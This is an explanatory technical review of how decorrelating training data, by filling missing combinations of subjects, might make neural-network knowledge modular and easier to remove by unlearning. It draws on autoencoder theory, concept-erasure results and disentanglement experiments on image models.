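# Decorrelating training data so that a network's knowledge can be separated and removed

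## The proposal and the three claims it rests on

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps everything else. The developers of a language model may want to remove private data, for instance, or the parts of virology that would help somebody build a weapon. A neural network consists of many simple units (neurons) connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers together to reduce the error on the training data, without sorting knowledge by subject. If two subjects always appear together in that data, the network may encode both in the same units, and deleting one then damages the other.

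The proposed remedy is to decorrelate the training data before training begins. Developers change the data so that the subject they may want to remove varies independently of the subjects they want to keep, or at least so that every combination of them occurs. They can resample existing documents, add altered copies, or write synthetic ones. They hope that training on this data will put the subjects in different places in the network, so that deleting one later leaves the others intact.

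### Why shared units make deletion costly

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "source variable" for a property that varies across the training data and that the network may encode. Examples are a document's topic and its language. The targeted variable is the one that developers want to be able to remove, and a benign variable is one that must survive the removal. A neuron is modular if its activity depends on only one source variable, and mixed-selective if it depends on several. Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed-selective" for cells in the prefrontal cortex, according to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*.

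Ablation means setting chosen units or parameters to zero. Ablating a modular neuron removes information about one variable. If a neuron's activity is instead s₁ + s₂, where s₁ is targeted and s₂ is benign, ablating it removes information about both. Such sharing is generally called entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover shared representations, processing pathways and parameters.

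*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) measured the effect in very small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each had to represent sixteen features with four hidden units, so the features had to share units. In thirty such networks, the researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis. After they removed B's direction, the output no longer detected B better than chance, but the squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.046. They also tried a gentler method, holding the compressing half of the network fixed and training the other half to stop outputting B. This left A's error unchanged, but B was still recoverable. When they restored a single number, the bias on B's output, the network again ranked inputs with B above inputs without it about 82% of the time, where 50% is chance. The researchers imposed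 this geometry by hand, so the numbers are weak evidence about real models, but they do show that a network can stop outputting a feature while still encoding it.

Unlearning researchers use two datasets: a forget set, on which the model should perform badly after removal, and a retain set, on which it should still perform well. For example, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used simple children's stories. They put every story containing a word such as "forest" or "tree" in the forget set, about a fifth of the data, and the rest in the retain set. To tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or merely performed poorly, they retrained it on 64 forget stories and checked how much of its performance returned. In language models, unlearning also damages performance well beyond the forget set. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that this damage weakens with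 semantic distance from the forget set but is still present in other domains.

### Units, subspaces and parameters

Two variables can be separate at one level of a network and mixed at another, and separation at each level permits a different kind of removal. If the units are modular, a developer can remove a variable by zeroing the units that carry it.

Separation into linear subspaces is a weaker condition. The activity of a layer is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a variable may correspond to a direction that doesn't lie along any of these axes. Suppose two neurons have activities s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. Both are mixed-selective, and ablating either harms both variables. But the direction of s₁, (1, 1), is orthogonal to the direction of s₂, (1, −1), so projecting out (1, 1) removes s₁ and leaves s₂ intact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and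 colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a rotation can make every neuron respond to several features while the feature directions stay orthogonal.

Linear concept erasure operates at this level. It replaces the activity x with Px + b, where the matrix P is chosen so that the result has zero covariance with the concept and no linear classifier can predict it. The effect on a benign direction depends on the angle between it and the targeted direction. Samanta and colleagues show that, if ρ is the cosine of that angle, projecting out the targeted direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the benign direction's squared length, or 36% at ρ = 0.8. A slanted projection can keep the benign direction intact, but it must amplify some activity by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.7 at ρ = 0.8 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99. When the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can remove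 one and keep the other.

Better projections have limited benefit. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) consider erasing gender from the representations of job applications. Gender is associated with profession in real data, so erasing it can make profession harder to predict. Their method, SPLICE, removes gender while exactly preserving the representations' covariance with profession. However, they also prove that an unregularised linear classifier refitted after the erasure makes the same predictions whichever projection is used to erase a given subspace. What the classifier can still learn therefore depends on which subspace was erased, and the correlation in the data helped determine that subspace. This is a reason to examine the data as well as the erasure method.

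An erasure of this kind changes the model's activations but leaves in place the weights that compute the concept. Separation into parameters would put the targeted knowledge into a known set of weights, which a developer could delete before releasing the model. Gradient routing determines that set before training, by masking the training updates so that chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. Decorrelating the data doesn't determine the set in advance, so a developer who relies on it has to find out after training where the separation appeared and at which level.

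### Correlation, independence and range

Imagine 100 documents that somebody has labelled for two yes-or-no variables: whether the document discusses virology (targeted) and whether it discusses cell biology (benign).

| | Cell biology | No cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Virology** | 45 | 5 |
| **No virology** | 5 | 45 |

The correlation here is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.8. Two variables are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other; formally, their joint distribution is the product of the marginals. Each subject appears in half of the documents, so independence would put 25 in every cell, instead of 45 or 5. The table does have range independence, which requires only that each variable can take its extreme values whatever values the others take. A combination in which every variable is at an extreme is called a corner, and all four corners of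 this table contain documents.

Now move the five documents on cell biology alone into the cell where both subjects occur.

| | Cell biology | No cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Virology** | 50 | 5 |
| **No virology** | 0 | 45 |

The correlation rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, but cell biology now never appears without virology, so range independence is lost. A retain set of documents without virology would therefore contain no cell biology, and could not be used to test whether knowledge of cell biology remained in the network after an unlearning run.

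People confuse zero correlation with independence partly because the two are equivalent for a pair of yes-or-no variables. This equivalence can fail when one variable has three values. Suppose political slant is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and heated language is present at both ends and absent in the middle. The correlation is exactly zero because the two ends cancel, but the slant completely determines the language. The data contain no calm text that slants in either direction, and a check on covariance alone would miss both this gap and the dependence.

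Independence implies both zero correlation and range independence, but neither of these implies independence. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, illustrate the difference between range independence and full independence with photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible. Their condition, factorised support, requires every combination of values to be possible, so for two yes-or-no variables, all four combinations must be able to occur. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, had already reached the same condition through work on causation. They proved that the dimensions of a disentangled representation must satisfy it under a positivity assumption, which says that a hidden common cause does not make any combination impossible.

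The difference matters for the proposal because filling a corner takes far fewer documents than equalising a table. In the linear theory of Dorrell and colleagues, filled corners are enough to make the best code modular. However, the theory assumes perfect reconstruction. When they allowed some error, points of very low probability no longer affected the best code, so a corner that holds only one document in a million may count as empty.

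### Three ways to change the table

Resampling drops, repeats or reweights existing documents. In the table with counts of 45, 5, 5 and 45, it can reach exact independence by keeping five documents from each cell, which discards 80 of the 100. It can also use each rare document nine times, which gives 45 in every cell, but each rare cell still has only five different texts. In the table with the empty cell, resampling cannot reach independence because no weight can fill that cell. Keeping five documents from each of the three filled cells lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5. Giving more weight to the virology-only documents would lower it further, but never to zero while both variables still vary.

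Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each document with only one variable changed. If an editor reverses the virology label in a copy of every document in the table with the empty cell, the 50 documents that cover both subjects yield 50 on cell biology alone. The full set then has 200 documents, 50 in each cell. This removes the correlation from any starting table, because every document is paired with a copy that has the opposite virology label. The method only works if the edit is possible. A simple rule can replace "he" with "she", but taking the virology out of a chapter on how viruses enter cells requires a writer, and what remains may not teach much cell biology.

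Synthetic data adds new documents to the thin or empty cells. One new text on cell biology without viruses would restore range independence in the strict sense, and 100 new texts would bring every cell to 50. The original texts don't limit what the writer can include. But if synthetic texts differ in style from natural ones and are mostly in particular cells, style becomes another source variable correlated with the subjects.

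All of these sums concern two variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations, and Roth and colleagues concede that no dataset of realistic size will contain them all. They settle for pairs of variables, which means 190 two-by-two tables with 760 cells in total.

### The three claims

The proposal works only if all of the following are true:

1. Changing the data separates the representation.
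2. Developers can remove knowledge from a separated representation with less damage to the rest.
3. The cost in performance, labels and text is bearable.

Evidence suggests that data statistics shape representations, though the network's capacity matters too. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters of related words were distinct with 200 hidden dimensions and weaker with 800, and they reappeared when the researchers added a penalty on large weights. Correlated features need not merge, however. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) cites evidence that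 networks trained on two spuriously correlated features tend to learn both.

The direction in which co-occurrence is changed also matters. Samanta and colleagues ran 1,200 small autoencoders, making two features co-occur less and less often. The share of networks that put the pair at opposite ends of one axis rose from 13 of 240 to 116 of 240. Features in their basic setup occur independently, so cutting co-occurrence below the chance level creates a new dependence. The manipulation also changed how often each feature occurred, so it does not isolate the cause. Still, the result is a reason not to treat decorrelation as keeping two subjects apart in the data.

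Wybitul and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether separation makes removal cleaner. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, separating biology from the other subjects to different degrees, and applied three unlearning methods to each. At an equal level of forgetting, the most separated models lost roughly four times less performance on the retain set under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was 1.3 times, with overlapping errors. However, the separation came from masking gradients, so the experiment does not show whether changing the data would have produced it. No degree of separation can prevent every removal from harming other capabilities. Cloud and colleagues point out that biological knowledge entails much of what a person needs to build a biological weapon, and that removing one capability may necessarily harm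 another that depends on it.

The claim about labeling effort and lost performance is the least settled of the three. Resampling and augmentation both require someone to label the documents for the targeted and benign variables before anyone knows what will need removing. The correlations are also useful to the model. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, they allowed accurate reconstruction with smaller weights, and a network trained on a decorrelated corpus may well do worse on ordinary text, where December and Christmas still appear together.

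Most of the existing experiments test only one of these claims. Dorrell and colleagues varied the data and measured how modular the units became, but did not study removal. Wybitul and colleagues removed knowledge without changing the data. Nobody appears to have altered a large language model's training corpus, obtained a separated representation, and then ablated it and measured the side effects.

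## A linear autoencoder in which missing combinations decide the code

The claim that changing the data separates the representation is easiest to check in a network small enough to solve on paper. Dorrell and colleagues solved one such network, a linear autoencoder, and worked out exactly which datasets give it modular neurons. They built on *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022), which proved that the neurons are modular if the source variables are statistically independent. Real data rarely meet that condition. The newer theory covers any dataset. In this theory, the code depends more on which extreme combinations of source values occur than on how often they occur.

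### The model and its two penalties

The network takes in a list of source variables s, computes the activities z of its hidden neurons, and reconstructs s from them:

z = Ws + b, s = Vz + c, z ≥ 0

The matrices W and V hold the weights, and b and c are biases, constants that the network adds whatever the input. The reconstruction must be exact, and no activity may fall below zero. Many networks meet both conditions. The best of them is the one that minimises

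⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²)

The first term is the squared activity, summed over the neurons and averaged over the dataset. The second is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the first. Dorrell and colleagues interpret both as energy use in a brain, but they point out that machine learning has close analogues: ReLU units, which output zero in place of any negative number, and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Unlike the small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, the model has more neurons than variables, so a shortage of neurons never forces variables to share them.

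The weight penalty alone cannot make the neurons modular. Each variable has an encoding vector, which lists how strongly the variable drives each neuron. For vectors of given lengths, the weight penalty is lowest when they are at right angles. A modular code meets this condition, but so does the mixed-selective pair s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ from the previous section. The weight penalty therefore favours separate subspaces, but whether those subspaces line up with single neurons depends on the activity penalty together with the ban on negative activity.

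Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with mean zero, and a mixed neuron has activity s₁ + s₂ + b. The bias b must raise the neuron's lowest activity to zero. If both variables are −1 in some example, b must be 2. Two modular neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, need a bias of only 1 each. A neuron's mean squared activity is its variance plus its squared bias. The total variance is the same in both codes, so they differ only in their squared biases, which total 2² = 4 for the mixed neuron and 1² + 1² = 2 for the modular pair. Now suppose the two variables never reach their minima together, and s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1, so its squared bias is 1, compared with a total of 2 for the modular pair.

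The example with s₁ at its minimum and s₂ at its maximum sets the bias of a neuron that computes s₁ − s₂. Each of the four corners therefore helps prevent a different kind of mixing.

If the variables are independent, all the corners occur and mixing never helps, as Whittington and colleagues proved. They also trained small linear networks on six independent variables, with and without the penalties and the ban on negative activity. Neurons became modular when all of these constraints were present, and removing any one produced a mixed code. Penalties that only encourage sparse activity did not have the same effect. One of their two main theorems, which covers networks that receive only a mixture of the variables, needed a later correction because the published version lacked some necessary assumptions.

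### An inequality and an ellipse

Theorem 2.1 of Dorrell and colleagues extends the comparison of biases to any number of variables, with any correlations between them. First subtract each variable's mean and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code is then modular if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ wⱼ² (min sⱼ)²

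for every list of weights w with at least two non-zero entries. (With only one, the two sides are equal.) Here min w·s is the lowest value that the weighted sum takes anywhere in the dataset, so the first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron. The right-hand side adds up the squared biases of the modular neurons that could replace it. The covariance term is there because correlation changes the variance of a mixed neuron: variables that rise together increase the variance of their sum and reduce the variance of their difference. The price λ does not appear at all.

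The proof considers one neuron at a time. If the inequality holds for every w, splitting a mixed neuron into its modular parts always lowers the activity cost and can be done without raising the weight cost, so no mixed code can be the best. If the inequality fails for some w, moving a small amount of activity from each modular neuron into a new neuron with those weights lowers the activity cost. The weight cost, which was already at its minimum, does not change to first order.

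The two tables of 100 documents in the previous section make a good test because they differ in only five documents. These cover only cell biology in the first table, and both virology and cell biology in the second. We code each subject as 1 when present and −1 when absent, and consider a neuron that computes virology minus cell biology.

| Mean squared activity | First table (all corners filled) | Second table (no cell biology alone) |
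|---|---|---|
| One mixed neuron, virology minus cell biology | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| The two modular neurons that could replace it | 4.0 | 3.8 |

In the second table, the mixed neuron is active only on the five documents about virology alone and silent on the other 95. In the first, the five documents about cell biology alone would push it down to −2, so it needs a bias of 2 and ends up active on almost every document. The other possible weights do no better there, so these five documents in a hundred are enough to make the modular code the best one, despite a correlation of 0.8. It would be the best at any correlation short of perfect, as long as all four corners stayed filled.

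Even when each variable has its own neuron, however, one variable can still predict the other. With the first table, a developer could ablate the virology neuron and leave the cell biology neuron intact. But anybody who could still read the cell biology neuron could correctly guess whether a document discussed virology for 90 of the 100 documents. Filled corners protect the benign variable from the ablation, but hiding the targeted variable from somebody who can see the benign one would require the two to be much closer to independent.

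Theorem 2.2 restates the inequality geometrically. It uses a matrix F with the squared minima on its diagonal and the negated covariances everywhere else. The points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The best code is modular if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the data points. If F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the curve extends to infinity, so no dataset can enclose it and the best code is mixed.

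For the first table, the hull is a square. Without correlation, the ellipse would be a circle reaching 71% of the way from the centre to each corner. At a correlation of 0.8, it reaches 95% of the way to the two rare corners and only 32% of the way to the two common ones. So correlation does matter in this theory, because it reduces how much can be missing from the rare corners before the code mixes. If the variables take many values, an uncorrelated dataset can lose a fair-sized piece of a corner, but a strongly correlated one can lose almost nothing from its rare corners.

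Dorrell and colleagues checked the theorems numerically. In one test, removing a single data point changed the optimised code from modular to mixed. They also generated many other datasets and measured the angle between the most mixed neuron's weights and the nearest source variable. The inequality correctly predicted which codes would be modular, whereas a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

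### Why checking pairs is not enough

With three or more variables, a dataset can contain every combination of every pair and still lack some combinations of all the variables. Suppose three variables take the values 1 and −1, and only four combinations occur, equally often: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Each pair of variables takes all four of its possible combinations equally often, so any two variables are statistically independent, but the third is always the product of the other two.

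Theorem 2.1 with w = (1, 1, 1) requires the square of the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ to exceed 3. The lowest value is −1, because (−1, −1, −1) never occurs. The condition becomes 1 > 3, which is false, so the best code is mixed.

When only four of the eight combinations occur, a simple mixed code beats the modular one. In both codes, every variable has an encoding vector of length a and the vectors are at right angles, so the weight penalty is the same. Each of the modular code's three neurons has activity 2a half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean squared activity is 2a², and the total is 6a². The mixed code has four neurons, one for each of the four combinations that occur. Exactly one neuron is active at any time, with activity 2a, so the total is 4a². If all eight combinations occur equally often, the inequality for the same w becomes 9 > 3, and the mixed code needs such large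 biases that its total rises to 12a², while the modular code's total stays at 6a².

The mixed code would make it awkward to remove one variable. Zeroing one of its four neurons wipes out all three variables on a quarter of the data and leaves the rest untouched. Projecting out the encoding vector for s₁ would work better. Because the encoding vectors are at right angles, this would make s₁ impossible to read linearly but leave s₂ and s₃ readable. But anybody who had s₂ and s₃ could still multiply them to get s₁ back, and no method of removal can prevent this because the dependence is in the data.

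The same example reveals a discrepancy in Corollary 2.3, which gives a simpler condition that guarantees a modular code. Dorrell and colleagues describe the condition as a joint distribution "supported on all extremal corners", which is correct. But their formula covers only pairs of variables. It requires that each variable can reach its minimum when any one other variable is at its minimum or maximum. The four-combination dataset satisfies this formula but fails Theorem 2.1. The discrepancy comes from the proof in the appendix, which replaces the minimum of a weighted sum with the sum of the separate minima. That step is valid only if a single data point puts every term at its minimum, so it requires support on the joint corners.

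The formula also leaves out the corner in which both variables are at their maximum, and this can matter even with only two variables. If a third of the documents discuss virology, a third cell biology and a third neither, then none discusses both, and that corner is empty. Always pairing the two subjects would also leave a corner empty. The formula is still satisfied, since either subject can be absent whether or not the other is present. Yet a neuron that fires only for documents on neither subject adds half as much to the loss as the two modular neurons that could replace it, so the best code is again mixed.

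These slips do not affect the two theorems or the main argument, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the corollary as a checklist. Roth and colleagues settled for checking pairs of variables, and in this model that check would have passed data that produce a mixed code. However, the model does not always need the full set of corners. If five variables have values 1 and −1, and the data contain only the sixteen combinations with an even number of −1s, half of the corners are missing. Any four of the variables are still independent, though, and the inequality holds for all weights. With equal weights, for instance, it is 9 > 5.

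### Cutting corners in trained nonlinear networks

The theorems apply to linear networks at their optimum. To find out whether trained nonlinear networks behave similarly, Dorrell and colleagues altered datasets by removing combinations around a corner, removing a similar amount of data from elsewhere, or adding correlation while keeping every corner. They compared the results at equal levels of statistical dependence between the variables. They measured modularity by how far each neuron carried information about only one variable, given the values of all the others. Without conditioning on the other variables, a neuron for one variable would also seem to carry information about every variable correlated with it.

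Their simplest task used an image of nine by nine pixels, divided into nine regions of nine pixels each, with a single pixel switched on. The network had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. It had one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units, with penalties on weights and activity, and the researchers trained it from five random starting points. When all 81 combinations of what and where were equally common, the hidden units split into one group for each variable.

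When the researchers then removed combinations from one corner of the nine-by-nine grid, some units responded to both variables. Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards, did much less harm, even in the extreme case, which also removed the outermost point of each corner. Duplicating examples along a diagonal, which correlates the variables but removes no combinations, also did less harm than cutting the corner at the same level of dependence. Losing a single corner point was not enough to mix the code. This fits the convex-hull test, because with nine values per variable the neighbours of the missing point still span nearly the same area.

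A nonlinear autoencoder gave the same pattern. Its data had three variables with 21 values each, and the encoder passed them through six latent units (the narrow middle layer). Removing the corners of the data mixed the code far more than either adding correlation or removing data from the centre.

The third test used Isaac3D, a set of realistic synthetic images in which the underlying variables are known. The researchers let six of the nine variables vary, which left 12,288 images. They trained an autoencoder that restricts each latent unit to ten values and heavily penalises large weights. These constraints are analogous to the original ones, but they allow negative activity. Missing corners were again the more important cause of mixing. Other researchers have tested many more image models on correlated variables, with less clear-cut results.

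The last of these tests used recurrent networks, which carry their activity forward from one time step to the next. A "teacher" network with two hidden units generated 10,000 sequences, and a "student" with 64 ReLU units learned to reproduce its outputs. The source variables were the teacher's two hidden activities. By choosing the teacher's inputs at each step, the researchers could give those activities nearly any joint distribution. The student stayed modular when they correlated the activities but kept the corners, and became mixed when they removed the corners. When they only thinned out the corners, modularity declined more slowly. Real datasets are more likely to have thin corners than perfectly full or empty ones.

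Another experiment, using a recurrent linear network, comes closest to what developers would do under the proposal. The network moved around a three-by-three room and had to track its position and its displacement from a reward. The reward was in one of two fixed places in some rooms and in a random place in others, and the researchers varied the share of random rooms. As long as any rooms were random, the network used separate neurons for position and reward, although the two were still correlated. Neurons began to encode both only when every room had a fixed reward. Adding some randomised data to the correlated dataset was therefore enough to keep the neurons separate, without removing the correlated data.

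Neurons that each encode a single variable can look entangled when an analysis leaves out one of the variables. This happened in a network of the same kind, which tracked three objects whose positions were random in 80% of rooms and in a fixed diagonal arrangement in the rest. Every neuron encoded one object. But when the researchers repeated their analysis using only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both of them, because the objects' positions were correlated. Developers could make the same mistake if they labelled their corpus for virology and cell biology but not for a third subject that often appears with them.

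All of these networks are small, and their agreement with the theory is qualitative. The theorems give a yes-or-no answer about mixing, whereas the trained networks became mixed by degrees. Still, corners mattered more than correlation in four quite different architectures, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to linear autoencoders.

### Rare corners and overlapping inputs

Dorrell and colleagues also dropped the assumption of perfect reconstruction and tested a dataset of four points, the corners of a square. One point had a probability of 0.01, and the other three were equally likely. When the training objective penalized reconstruction errors heavily, the best code was modular. With a lighter penalty, the best code mixed the two variables and left some error on the rare point. A corner that makes up one in a hundred samples can therefore have the same effect as an empty one, depending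 on how the objective weighs errors against the other penalties. Nobody can calculate from the theorem how many documents a real model would need.

The original model also assumes that the source variables arrive separately, or at least along directions at right angles. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, dropped this requirement and let the input be any linear mixture of the variables, as long as the mixing loses no information. If two variables push the input in similar directions, the weight penalty encourages the network to encode them in similar directions too. This can produce a mixed code where the original theorem would predict a modular one. It can also make the code modular when the theorem would predict mixing, because the effect of the weight penalty may cancel the effect of a missing corner.

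Their new condition is still a test of whether the convex hull encloses an ellipse, but the ellipse now depends on the overlap between the inputs and on λ. They also specify where the two shapes may touch, which settles cases where a mixed code would tie with the modular one. When the inputs are at right angles, λ cancels out and the ellipse is the same as in the old condition.

This matters for text because virology and cell biology share a lot of vocabulary. A developer could fill every cell of the two-by-two table and still get a mixed code because the documents overlap. The same paper derives a similar condition for imperfect reconstruction, which also closes part of the first gap. Such conditions are harder to apply to many variables. The researchers note that checking related conditions is often NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows.

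### Why training may reach a mixed code anyway

A dataset with every corner filled does not produce modular neurons in a network without the right penalties. Dorrell and colleagues trained their what-where network on the complete grid, but without penalties on activity or weights and without the ban on negative activity. It learned the task, and its units responded to both variables. Language models are usually trained with weight decay but no penalty on activity. In the linear model, weight decay would at most favour separate directions, so this result gives little reason to expect modular neurons in a language model, however well balanced its corpus.

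Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, explain how ordinary training can produce shared units. They trained ReLU networks to output an object's properties, given the object and a context. Some properties were the same in every context, while others applied in only one. Every object appeared in every context, which is what a developer would hope to achieve by decorrelating the two inputs. The researchers added no penalty favouring context-specific neurons.

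A ReLU network is hard to analyse because each unit switches on and off depending on the input. The researchers therefore built a second network from linear pathways, with gates that fixed in advance which inputs each pathway processed. They looked for gates that made this network learn exactly as the ReLU network did. With three contexts, the matching network had one pathway that was always on and three that were each on in two of the contexts. No neuron in the ReLU network served only one context.

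This happens because shared pathways learn faster. A linear pathway learns faster when its inputs and targets are more strongly correlated, and it learns only from the examples for which it is switched on. Jarvis and colleagues prove that removing input features or output labels can never strengthen the leading correlation. A pathway that serves two contexts has more to learn from than one that serves a single context, so it reduces the error sooner and leaves less for any specialised pathway to learn. When the researchers simulated a network with one pathway per context, it learned more slowly and its loss curve did not match that of the ReLU network.

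More contexts made the sharing worse. In networks with three, four and five contexts, each context pathway was active in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer did not help. The first layer became common to all inputs, and the second had the same kind of shared pathways as before.

This would make ablation very destructive. With five contexts, each context relies on four of the five context pathways. Zeroing all the neurons active in one context, except those that are always on, would leave only one context pathway, so each of the other four contexts would lose three of the four pathways it depends on. The pathways have a clear structure, but it is unsuited to removing a context by deleting neurons.

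The result is compatible with the theory of the linear autoencoder. Jarvis and colleagues did not penalise activity, and their contexts exclude one another, so two contexts never occur together. Their task also requires the network to combine object and context nonlinearly, whereas the autoencoder only has to copy its variables. Their exact match between the two kinds of network holds for small, highly structured tasks, and with two hidden layers it became approximate, with noticeable variation between runs. They add a second reason for units to be shared. A missing corner lowers the penalty for sharing in the autoencoder, while in their networks shared units learn faster, even when every object appears in every context.

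## Image models trained on correlated factors

Researchers who study image models call source variables "factors of variation", or "factors". They call a code disentangled if each of its numbers depends on only one factor, which is what "modular" means for a neuron. Most of their models have learned from synthetic images whose factors vary independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models to test the effect of correlated factors (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2021). Correlation appears more harmful in their results than in those of Dorrell and colleagues, who found that it did little harm as long as the corners stayed filled.

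### Five correlated datasets

Each model was a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into ten numbers, called latents, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error and pulls the latents towards a prior, a fixed distribution in which they are independent. The main study compared six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, which add different penalties to encourage disentangled latents.

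Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair of factors in each dataset and let the rest vary independently. Three of their datasets came from Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated images of an object in a room. In these three, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle, its colour with its size, or its colour with the viewing angle. In dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, they correlated orientation with horizontal position. In MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, they correlated the arm's two degrees of freedom.

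If both factors are rescaled from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²). A smaller σ keeps the data closer to the diagonal, where the two factors are equal. The researchers used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and uncorrelated data for comparison. For each dataset and each σ, they trained 180 models, using six methods with six settings each and five random seeds per setting. They did not run the two weakest conditions on the datasets involving colour, so this part of the study had 2,880 models.

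To measure entanglement, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recorded how much each latent contributed. They then linked each factor to the latents whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The score for a pair of factors is the highest threshold at which shared latents still connect them, so a higher score means more sharing.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
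|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement increased with correlation in all three datasets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. The two pairs of factors involving colour, both from Shapes3D, had entanglement scores of 0.29 and 0.25 at σ = 0.2, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for other pairs. Standard measures of disentanglement average over all the factors and showed no clear trend, so a developer who checked only an average could miss entanglement in a single pair.

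These experiments do not separate the effect of correlation from that of missing corners, because a smaller σ both strengthens the correlation and leaves fewer images in the corners. By the formula above, an image at one of the two rare corners is 36% as likely as one on the diagonal at σ = 0.7, 4% as likely at σ = 0.4, and about 0.0004% as likely at σ = 0.2. The most entangled models were therefore trained on practically no images of large objects at small viewing angles. Dorrell and colleagues separated the two effects in their test on Isaac3D, where missing corners mattered more than correlation.

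### Why a VAE that fits correlated data mixes the factors

Träuble and colleagues also prove that a VAE of this kind cannot both match correlated data perfectly and be disentangled. A trained VAE generates images by drawing independent latents from the prior and decoding them. If each latent controls one factor, the factors in the generated images are independent too. The model then generates large objects at small angles far more often than they appear in the data, which contain almost none. As a result, its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the training data, is lower than it could be. An entangled model can avoid this problem by using latents that are independent of each other but each depend on both factors.

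The proof implies that a disentangled model's loss is at least the mutual information between the factors, which is the amount that one reveals about the other. For two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.8, this is about 0.74 bits per image. Making the factors independent removes the loss, but it doesn't by itself favour a disentangled code. Two independent normal variables with equal variance remain independent after any rotation, so a model can mix them without lowering its likelihood.

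The proof relies on the fixed prior with independent latents. The autoencoder of Dorrell and colleagues has no such prior, and its best code can stay modular even when the factors are strongly correlated. Ordinary language models don't force their activations to follow an independent prior either, so the proof gives no direct reason to expect correlated text to entangle them.

### Repairing the code after training

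At σ = 0.2, the least entangled model on Shapes3D used two latents for size and viewing angle. One latent changed both factors in the direction of the correlation, and the other changed them against it. This is much like the earlier code s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, which a rotation can separate. The model could also reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that it had never seen. The latents for these new images continued the grid formed by the training images, so the model had kept the two factors distinct even though neither had its own latent.

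The researchers could therefore repair the latent code without retraining the model. They identified the two entangled latents, fitted a linear regression to predict size and angle from them, and replaced the latents with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels instead lowered the score only to 0.15 at σ = 0.2 and left it at 0.10 at σ = 0.4.

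Linear regression failed when other latents were also involved or when a factor had no natural order, as with colour. A small neural network, fitted to 1,000 labelled images in which the factors varied independently, did better on colour but was only partly successful, reducing the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size and from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle.

The researchers instead trained the remaining 1,380 models on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They didn't tell the model which factor differed, and made it use the same values for the latents that appeared unchanged. The resulting codes were much better disentangled, often perfectly, at every strength of correlation. In the first 360 of these models, the second image in each pair also followed the correlation, so the pairs did not add any missing combinations of factors. Counterfactual copies of documents might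 similarly help even if they left the correlation in place. However, the image models' training objective used the pairing, while ordinary language model training would treat the two copies as unrelated documents.

### Asking for a rectangular range

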